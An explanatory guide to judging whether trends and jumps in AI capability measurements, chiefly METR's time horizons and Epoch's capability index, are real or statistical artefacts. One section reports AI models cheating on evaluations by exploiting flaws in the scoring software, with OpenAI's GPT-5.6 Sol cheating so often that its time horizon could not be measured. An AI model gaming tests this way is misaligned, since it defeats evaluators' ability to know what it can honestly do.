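# How to judge whether a trend or a sudden jump in AI capabilities is real

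## The question, the measures and the basic terms

Researchers who track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually plot it on a chart. Each point represents one model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. The horizontal axis shows when the model was released, and the vertical axis shows a score for what it can do. Forecasters fit a line through the points and extend it to estimate what AI models will be able to do next year.

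When a new AI model scores above the trend line, a forecaster has to judge whether the trend has changed. Greenblatt (2025) considered this question after GPT-5 came out, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, using a popular measure, the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. That length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump.

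The same question came up again in November 2026, with higher stakes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its AI models roughly twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's report the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm among people who fear an AI takeover.

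### Four readings of a high point

Suppose the length of task AI models can complete has doubled every six months, and the fitted trend line predicts 100 minutes for today. A new AI model scores 200 minutes, one doubling above the line. A jump is a single result far above the extrapolated trend, whatever its cause. Forecasters often confuse four explanations for a jump that lead to very different forecasts.

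The high score may be noise, meaning that the AI model's true value is 100 minutes and luck in the choice of tasks or in the test runs pushed the measurement up. In that case, the forecast should not change, and the old trend line still gives 400 minutes in a year.

A sudden jump may be a level shift, a one-off rise after which the old slope continues. For example, a company might train a much larger AI model than anyone had before, gain an extra doubling from it, and then go on improving at the usual pace. The new trend line would run parallel to the old one, one doubling higher.

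A break is a lasting change in the trend's slope. If the doubling time fell a year ago from six months to four, AI models have since gained three doublings instead of two, which puts the newest model at 200 minutes. At that pace, they will gain three more in the coming year.

Under steady curvature, the pace changes continuously, so there is no single date when it changed. Suppose the pace rises evenly from two doublings a year twelve months ago to four today and six a year from now. The past year then brought three doublings, which again gives 200 minutes, and the next year brings five. In a real series, the bend would also appear in the older points, and a forecaster would look for it there.

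| Reading | True value today | Forecast for one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100 minutes | 400 minutes (about 7 hours) |
| Level shift | 200 minutes | 800 minutes (about 13 hours) |
| Break | 200 minutes | 1,600 minutes (about 27 hours) |
| Steady curvature | 200 minutes | 6,400 minutes (about 107 hours) |

The forecasts differ by a factor of 16, and the new point alone is not enough to choose between them, because a level shift, a break and a curve can all pass exactly through 200 minutes. To tell these apart, a forecaster needs later points or a closer look at the earlier ones. To rule out noise, the forecaster needs to know how far a single measurement tends to stray. These explanations can also combine, and a curve can bend downwards as well as upwards.

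The argument for upward curvature is partly theoretical. In a METR note on the limits of its measure, one of the main researchers behind the measure accepts that an artificial general intelligence, able to do any intellectual task a human can, would have no upper limit on task length, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. But he adds that there is little data on how sharply the curve will bend. In a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing that parameter alone can shift the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

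The dispute over Anthropic is largely about whether its results show a level shift (a single step) or a break (a change in slope). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the unreleased AI models METR also measured make it untenable to explain the rise as a single step at Anthropic's Claude Mythos with the pace otherwise unchanged, though he grants that someone could argue for this from the public models alone. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user's post that redraws the chart, finds that a step at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also changes, to 1.63 times its earlier value.

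The size of the claimed speed-up depends both on how much of the rise one attributes to the step and on the baseline used for comparison. Infobae reports that METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

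### The time horizon

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure because AI models quickly reach scores near 100% on ordinary benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems. A benchmark then no longer separates good models from better ones, and no single benchmark had a wide enough range to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025.

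The researchers' method has three steps. First, they collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed professionals they hired to do most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the longest, speeding up a financial backtesting program with custom code for graphics chips, takes eight hours. When several people finished a task, the researchers took the geometric mean of their times.

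Next, each AI model attempts the same tasks several times, using software that lets it run commands and edit files. An automatic scorer marks each attempt.

The last step turns successes and failures into one number. AI models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes that decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that runs between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the input to the curve as the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, the probability of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes is

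p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(H / t)))

where H is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals H the logarithm is zero and p is one half, so H is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Take H = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. The AI model then succeeds on about 65% of half-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which the curve crosses 80%, is 12 minutes. That ratio is typical: Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons roughly five times shorter than the 50% ones.

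A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long an AI model works alone. AI models usually finish a task several times faster than a human. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current chart, reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. A person who already knows the code would often be much faster.

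The tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic marking. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal research work. In those figures, AI models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustment) and nine minutes at Google. Estimates of the 80% time horizon on METR's scale are more than 30 times higher. A break in METR's series would therefore be a real change in performance on METR's kind of task, but judging whether it carries over to other work requires separate evidence.

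### The log scale and a dataset to work with

Charts of time horizons almost always use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 minute to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 minutes to 200. On an ordinary axis with room for a five-hour value, everything before 2024 would lie flat along the bottom. The log axis also makes steady exponential growth easy to recognise. If a time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T days, then after *d* days it is

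H(d) = H₀ · 2^(d/T), or equally log₂ H(d) = log₂ H₀ + d/T

The second form is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T, where T is the doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. A straight line on the log chart means a constant doubling time, and a steeper line means a shorter one.

METR reports that an exponential trend fit the data on AI models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, which is why it chose this form. Using a log axis assumes that every doubling of the time horizon is a comparable step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dispute this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimate that an AI model gets from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

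In January 2026, METR published revised estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. Five of these estimates make a convenient dataset. The last column gives the base-2 logarithm, so a difference of 1 is one doubling.

| AI model | Release date | Days after GPT-4 | Time horizon (minutes) | log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 |
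| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 |

Dividing the days between any two rows by the difference in the last column gives a rough doubling time. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is 713 / 4.10, or 174 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it is 273 / 2.41, or 113 days. The apparent speedup may be due to chance, because each value could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and errors that large can greatly change the slope of a line through only two points.

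METR calculates its doubling times by fitting a trend to its frontier series, the AI models that beat all earlier ones when they came out. The same release gives three doubling times, from fits that differ only in their start date.

| Period of the fit | Doubling time (days) | Growth in one year | Forecast one year after Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full series, from 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
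| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 17.4 times | 93 hours |

The forecasts in the last column start from 320 minutes and apply each doubling time for 365 days. A forecaster who accepts that progress sped up in 2024 gets a result nearly five times higher than one who trusts the full series, but the claim of a speed-up needs its own test. The full series combines METR's new estimates with older ones because METR did not retest the AI models from before 2023.

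These numbers are for worked examples and do not describe the present state of AI. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the set of equations that turns test results into time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered the estimated time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 but not compared with the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

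In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives its time horizon as at least 16 hours. The figure is a lower bound because METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks. A month after adding Mythos Preview, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how one counted the many runs in which the AI model cheated (METR, 2026).

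*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November. It adds some tasks that are far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, while AI models remain weaker at work that requires judgement.

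### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second main measure needs no timed humans. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each AI model one score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method and compare it to chess ratings. Each AI model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and each benchmark also has a slope *a* for how quickly scores on it climb. An S-shaped curve links them, which one can write in its simplest form as

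expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (C − D)))

An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a = 1, an AI model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, one four units above scores 98%, and one six units above scores 99.8%. The last two differ in capability as much as the first two, but their scores are less than two percentage points apart. A harder benchmark, on which both land near the middle of the curve, would separate them. The statistical model estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so the capability estimates of two AI models can be compared even if nobody ran them on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used this method to combine about 40 benchmarks and about 200 AI models.

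The index assumes that a single number can describe what an AI model can do, an assumption Ho and colleagues themselves call over-simplified. Problems with its benchmarks also affect the index, including some developers' practice of tuning AI models to particular tests.

The ECI uses a linear axis. It tends to move in step with the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the AI models that METR had measured, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to Naam. So if the ECI grows by a fixed number of points a year, the time horizon's doubling time is roughly constant. A break, a level shift or a curve means the same thing on both charts.

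### The statistical terms

Six terms from statistics cover most of what is needed to decide between the readings. To illustrate them, suppose someone flips a coin ten times and gets eight heads.

The null hypothesis is the one we try to reject with a significance test. In the coin example, it is that the coin is fair, and on a chart of AI progress, it is usually that the old trend continues. A rival hypothesis is a stated alternative that assigns its own probabilities to the same data, for example that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, or that the slope doubled in October 2025.

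The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For example, the null hypothesis might be that a coin is fair, and the observed result eight heads in ten tosses. A fair coin gives eight or more heads in 56 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, so the p-value is 0.055 (counting only an excess of heads). People often misread the p-value as the probability that the coin is fair.

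A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. A standard method gives an interval from 0.44 to 0.97 for the coin's true rate of heads after the ten flips. That range includes 0.5, so the flips don't rule out a fair coin or a very biased one.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of exactly the observed data if that hypothesis is true (or the probability density, for a continuous measurement such as a time horizon). Eight heads in ten flips has probability 0.044 with a fair coin and 0.302 with the 80% coin. The likelihood ratio is one likelihood divided by the other. Here it is 0.302 / 0.044 = 6.9, so the data are about seven times as probable under the rival hypothesis (the 80% coin) as under the null (the fair coin).

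Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the p-value or the likelihood ratio is the better guide, and the coin example shows one practical difference. If the rival hypothesis is 60% heads instead of 80%, the likelihood ratio falls from 6.9 to 2.8, while the p-value stays at 0.055 because it doesn't depend on the rival. A likelihood ratio therefore requires a specific alternative. To calculate one for the claim that progress has sped up, we first have to specify how much it sped up and when the change began.

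## How uncertain each point on the chart is

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each time horizon. For GPT-5, it estimated 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. The interval accounts for only some sources of error, so anyone fitting a line through such points needs to know how METR calculates it.

### From test runs to an error bar

The calculation starts from the logistic curve, in which the time horizon H and the steepness β determine the probability p of success at each task length. For each AI model, METR looks for the values of H and β that make the observed results most probable. In practice that means maximising

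Σ w · (S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p))

The sum runs over all tasks, S is the share of runs in which the AI model succeeded at a task, and *w* is the task's weight. The weights are there because the 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. A task in a family of *n* has weight 1/√n, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three tasks that are each the only one in their family.

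Each AI model attempted each task eight times in the original study, and METR's current page gives the number as six. That makes well over a thousand results per AI model. If these results were independent, they would give a very precise estimate of H, but Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption "certainly wrong". An AI model that lacks one necessary piece of knowledge may fail all eight runs of a task, and those eight failures provide little more information than one would.

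METR therefore uses a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the luck of the sample by drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, so that the same item can come up more than once. METR draws at three levels:

1. Draw as many families as the suite contains, at random and with replacement. Some families come up two or three times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
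2. Within each of these families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each of these tasks, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights, fit the curve again and write down the new H.
5. Repeat. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting values form the interval.

Suppose a suite has ten families of ten tasks, and an AI model solves every task in five families and none in the other five. Its success rate is 50%. If we treat the 100 tasks as independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. But the tasks within each family all had the same result, so the suite gives only ten independent results, and the standard error is √(0.25/10), about 16 points. Ignoring the families would make the error bar about a third as long as it should be.

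Expressing the interval in doublings helps when working with trends. GPT-5's interval is log₂(480/117) = 2.04 doublings wide. A 95% interval usually spans about 3.92 standard errors, so GPT-5's standard error is 0.52 doublings. The same calculation gives 0.54 for both GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Half a doubling is a reasonable rule of thumb for the standard error of an AI model well inside the range of the tasks.

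The interval stretches further upwards near the top of that range. The upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the original 170 tasks, and 2.3 times with a set of 228 that included more long tasks. To find where a model's curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and there were few of those for Claude Opus 4.5. METR gives only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview for the same reason.

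### Errors that the AI models share

All the AI models face the same tasks, so if the one-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every capable model gets a time horizon that is too long. To measure the strength of this effect, Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success rate on each task exceeded what the curve predicts for a task of that length. These surpluses had an average correlation of 0.40 between models, so a task that was unexpectedly easy for one model tended to be unexpectedly easy for the others.

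An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor does not change the slope. If we double all the values, GPT-4 goes from 3.5 to 7 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 to 640. The time horizon still doubles 6.5 times in the 986 days between them, or once every 151 days.

When two AI models have standard errors s₁ and s₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference between them is

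√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ · s₁ · s₂)

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.58 doublings above GPT-5. The standard error of that gap would be 0.75 doublings if the two models' errors were independent, and 0.53 if they had a correlation of 0.5, a value assumed here for illustration. The comparison is more precise than the two separate error bars suggest, but it still doesn't establish that Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead. METR's note on the limits of the measure likewise describes error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller", and says it makes little sense to care whether an AI model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

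The slope of a long series is much more certain than any single point on it. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to 2025, with an interval from 171 to 249 days, or about 19% either way. Time horizons doubled around ten times in that period, so an error of a factor of two at one end would change the average pace by only about a tenth.

This advantage disappears over a short period. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon rose by 2.41 doublings in 273 days. With the same assumed correlation, the 95% range for that rise is about 1.4 to 3.4 doublings, which means a doubling time of 80 to 190 days. A fit through more AI models gives a narrower range. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

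To account for errors that the AI models share in a trend, an analyst draws one set of tasks in each bootstrap round and uses it for all the models. The analyst then fits a line through the new time horizons and records its slope. The spread of those slopes gives the interval for the trend. Drawing a separate set of tasks for each model would treat the shared errors as independent and misstate the uncertainty in the slope.

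Some errors affect only part of the chart, though. GPT-4's time horizon depends mainly on tasks of a few minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's depends mainly on tasks of several hours. A mistake about the long tasks therefore moves only the recent points, which changes the slope. Such a mistake is a real risk because METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the rest would take people. METR's Tom Cunningham notes that if those estimates are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

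### METR's audit of its own estimates

The bootstrap measures the uncertainty that comes from sampling tasks and runs. It treats the human times, the shape of the curve and the choice of task suite as fixed. In March 2026, after finding a mistake in its statistical model, METR examined what happens when these change.

The mistake was a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians add such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a fit from following noise, but METR's was strong enough to make every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong AI model, which succeeds at most tasks in the suite, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated time horizon is too long. For a weak AI model, the estimate tends to be too short. Together, these errors made the trend look steeper.

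Removing the penalty lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. A change like that affects the trend more when the series is short. If Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell by the full 20% and those of earlier AI models stayed the same, the doubling time would go from 151 to 159 days measured from GPT-4, and from 113 to 131 days measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Because of the logistic curve's shape, failures on very short tasks can raise the estimated time horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. In the formula above, a failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts ten times as much as one where it predicts 50%. Flattening the whole curve reduces this penalty but moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR demonstrated the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring AI model it had tested at the time. When METR replaced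 all results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR also tried eleven other curves and fitting methods. To compare them, it left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one steepness for all AI models predicted best, whereas METR's published values use a separate steepness for each model. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy, and the curve with the shared steepness predicted best on 11 of them.

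METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but 34 of the 228 are public. Leaving these out changes most models' time horizons by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks of about eight hours each. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Claude Opus 4.6 is just good at this type of task, which involves making code run faster or improving a result. Even if that is right, the model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on a few tasks.

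METR was least sure about how long the tasks take humans. It estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher guessed its length, and METR estimates that 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of four. These errors add noise and also bias the results, because the tasks with the longest listed times are partly those whose times METR overestimated. An AI model that solves them gets too much credit.

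To estimate how much noise in the human times inflates the time horizons, METR added more noise, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, but the method is rough, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. The correction made little difference for AI models before Claude Opus 4.5.

| Analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Change |
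|---|---|---|
| As published after the March fix | 11 h 59 min | |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | −25% |
| One steepness for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | −30% |
| Corrected for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | −55% |

METR finds that reasonable analysis choices generally give results within its very wide confidence intervals, and it still regards the selection of tasks as the main source of uncertainty. But all the alternatives in the table lower the published value, and several barely change the estimates for older AI models. So if the newest point is above the trend, part of the gap would probably disappear under another defensible analysis.

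A later check gives some reassurance about the long-run trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, using code that AI wrote almost entirely. This widened the intervals around time horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is compatible with METR's large correction to Claude Opus 4.6, because one point at the end of a long series barely affects the overall slope, though it affects a claim about the past six months much more. ErnestScribbler also names a bias that the available data can't test. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and correcting them could change the doubling time.

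### A new set of tasks gives a new trend

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from the original 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or AI models could easily cheat. It then retested 14 AI models.

| AI model | Time horizon with 170 tasks (minutes) | With 228 tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
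| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

With the new tasks, the estimates for older AI models fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend line became steeper. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the doubling time is 188 days with the old tasks and 148 with the new. In METR's own fits, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. Most, but not all, of the AI models appear in both the old and new fits. The doubling time for the full series from 2019, which reuses the old values for the earliest AI models, stayed at 196 days.

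METR considered whether the change came from switching its testing software from its own program to one from the UK's AI Security Institute. Tests of the same AI models with both programs showed small differences, so the software explains only a minor part of the change. METR thinks a more likely cause is that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for which tasks to include, and tasks that take humans the same time can differ in how hard they are for AI. If the new long tasks are easier for AI models than the old long ones, and the new short tasks are harder than the old short ones, the trend steepens without any change in the models.

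The new doubling time since 2023 lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this comparison is too lenient. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the old tasks are still in the suite, some of them revised. Two estimates that share most of their tasks should agree more closely.

A forecaster who compared GPT-4's old value with GPT-5's new one would have measured a change in the tasks as well as a change in AI. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, creates the same risk because it changed the set of tasks again. Some of the new tasks also require judgement. In one, AI models designed tests for AI and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of them useful. Human scoring adds a source of error that automatic scoring doesn't have,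 because two graders can disagree about the same piece of work.

### When the rules of the test decide the result

AI models sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs where this may have happened, and several people review the suspicious ones. METR then has to decide how to count them.

For most AI models, it matters little how METR counts runs in which the model cheated. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public AI model METR had evaluated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, when METR counted cheating runs as failures, as it normally does. When METR counted them as successes, the time horizon was over 270 hours. Discarding the cheating runs removed data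 from some of the most informative tasks and left the estimate too uncertain to use.

The two values are 4.6 doublings apart, about nine times the standard error of an ordinary point. More runs would not close that gap. A run in which the AI model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. METR treated none of its results for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement.

The software around an AI model, often called a harness, can matter just as much. It gives the model the task, carries out the model's actions and determines what the model can still see of its earlier steps. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that humans can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context (*OpenAI's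 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

Both scores are for the same AI model on the same day. The higher one is useful for knowing what GPT-6 Astra can do with OpenAI's tools. For a trend, the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. A chart that connected earlier results from the standard harness to the 99.9% score would show a jump 37 percentage points too large.

### Checks before fitting a line

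1. Write down the interval for every point and convert it to doublings: take log₂ of the upper end divided by the lower end, then divide by 3.92 for a rough standard error. If the interval is very lopsided, keep both ends instead.
2. Confirm that all points come from the same version of the task suite. Where the version changed, use only AI models that the evaluator tested again, or fit each version separately.
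3. Confirm that the harness and the limits on time and computing were the same. If an AI model has two scores, choose the one that matches the older points before looking at which fits the trend.
4. Find out how the evaluator counted cheating. If another rule would move a point by more than its error bar, plot the whole range or leave the point out of the fit.
5. Count the tasks that the newest AI model still fails. If few remain, treat its score as a lower bound. For METR's suite of 228 tasks, that applies above 16 hours.
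6. Look up how many of the longest tasks have measured human times and how many have estimates.
7. Recalculate the newest point and the one before it with at least one other reasonable method, such as private tasks only or a shared steepness. Note how much of the gap between them survives.
8. Calculate the error of the slope from bootstrap rounds in which all AI models face the same draw of tasks. If only separate error bars are available, try several values for the correlation and report how much the answer changes.

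## Jumps created by the scale of measurement

The shape of a chart depends on how the evaluator turns performance into a score, even if every point is exact. Some scoring rules make steady improvement look sudden.

### Ten steps in a row

Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. Suppose a task takes L steps, an AI model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The probability of a fully correct answer is then

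P = p^L

On a ten-step task, raising the chance of getting each step right (p) from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the chance of getting all ten right (P) from 0.11 to 0.60. The table shows seven AI models, each with a p 5 percentage points higher than the one before.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps in ten | Exact-match score | log₂ of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.01 | −6.2 |
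| 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.03 | −5.1 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.06 | −4.2 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 | −3.2 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.20 | −2.3 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 | −1.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.7 |

The number of wrong steps falls by half a step with each model, but the exact-match score hardly moves at first and then rises steeply. A forecaster who had seen only the first four scores, and expected the latest rise to repeat, would predict 0.16, 0.21 and 0.26 for the next three AI models. The models would score 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60.

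This happens because the slope of p^L is L · p^(L−1), which grows quickly with p. Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.2 points to the score at p = 0.65 and about 6 points at p = 0.95. Most of the bend disappears on a log axis, because log P is L · log p, which is nearly a straight line over this range.

A small test makes the effect look even sharper. An AI model with 60% accuracy per step has an exact-match score of 0.6%. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 55% chance of getting none right, and the chart would then make it look as if the model can't do the task at all. With 1,000 questions, the chance of getting none right is 0.2%.

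### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s researchers saw many such leaps as they trained larger AI models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of them. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. Its charts plot performance against training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, instead of release date. For an emergent ability, performance stays close to random guessing until compute reaches some threshold, then rises well above the level of guessing.

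OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until it reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

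Wei and colleagues knew that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. For six of the tasks, they also looked at cross-entropy loss, which falls as an AI model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss improved even among small AI models whose scores stayed near chance. But they considered the scoring rule "at best an incomplete explanation" of the jumps. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer, and they couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

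Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule might well explain the reported jumps. Their argument starts from the ten-step formula, with tokens as the steps. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. If the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, the exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is roughly

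P(N) ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The part in square brackets is the probability of getting one token right. It rises smoothly with N, and the power L turns that rise into a leap. A score that counts the wrong tokens is about L · (1 − p), which has no leap in it.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can create a jump, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only exactly correct answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest version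 scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as it would if each token had the same independent chance of being correct. With only four model sizes, though, the tests could have missed a fairly abrupt change between two of them.

For other AI models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to work from published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Only four of its 39 preferred scoring rules had produced jumps that earlier researchers labelled as emergent, and two of those, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the AI model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.45 to 0.55 lifts the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared distance between that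 probability and 1, only improves from 0.30 to 0.20. Classification tasks can therefore also have a scoring rule with a threshold, which answers the objection about them. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, its jumps disappeared.

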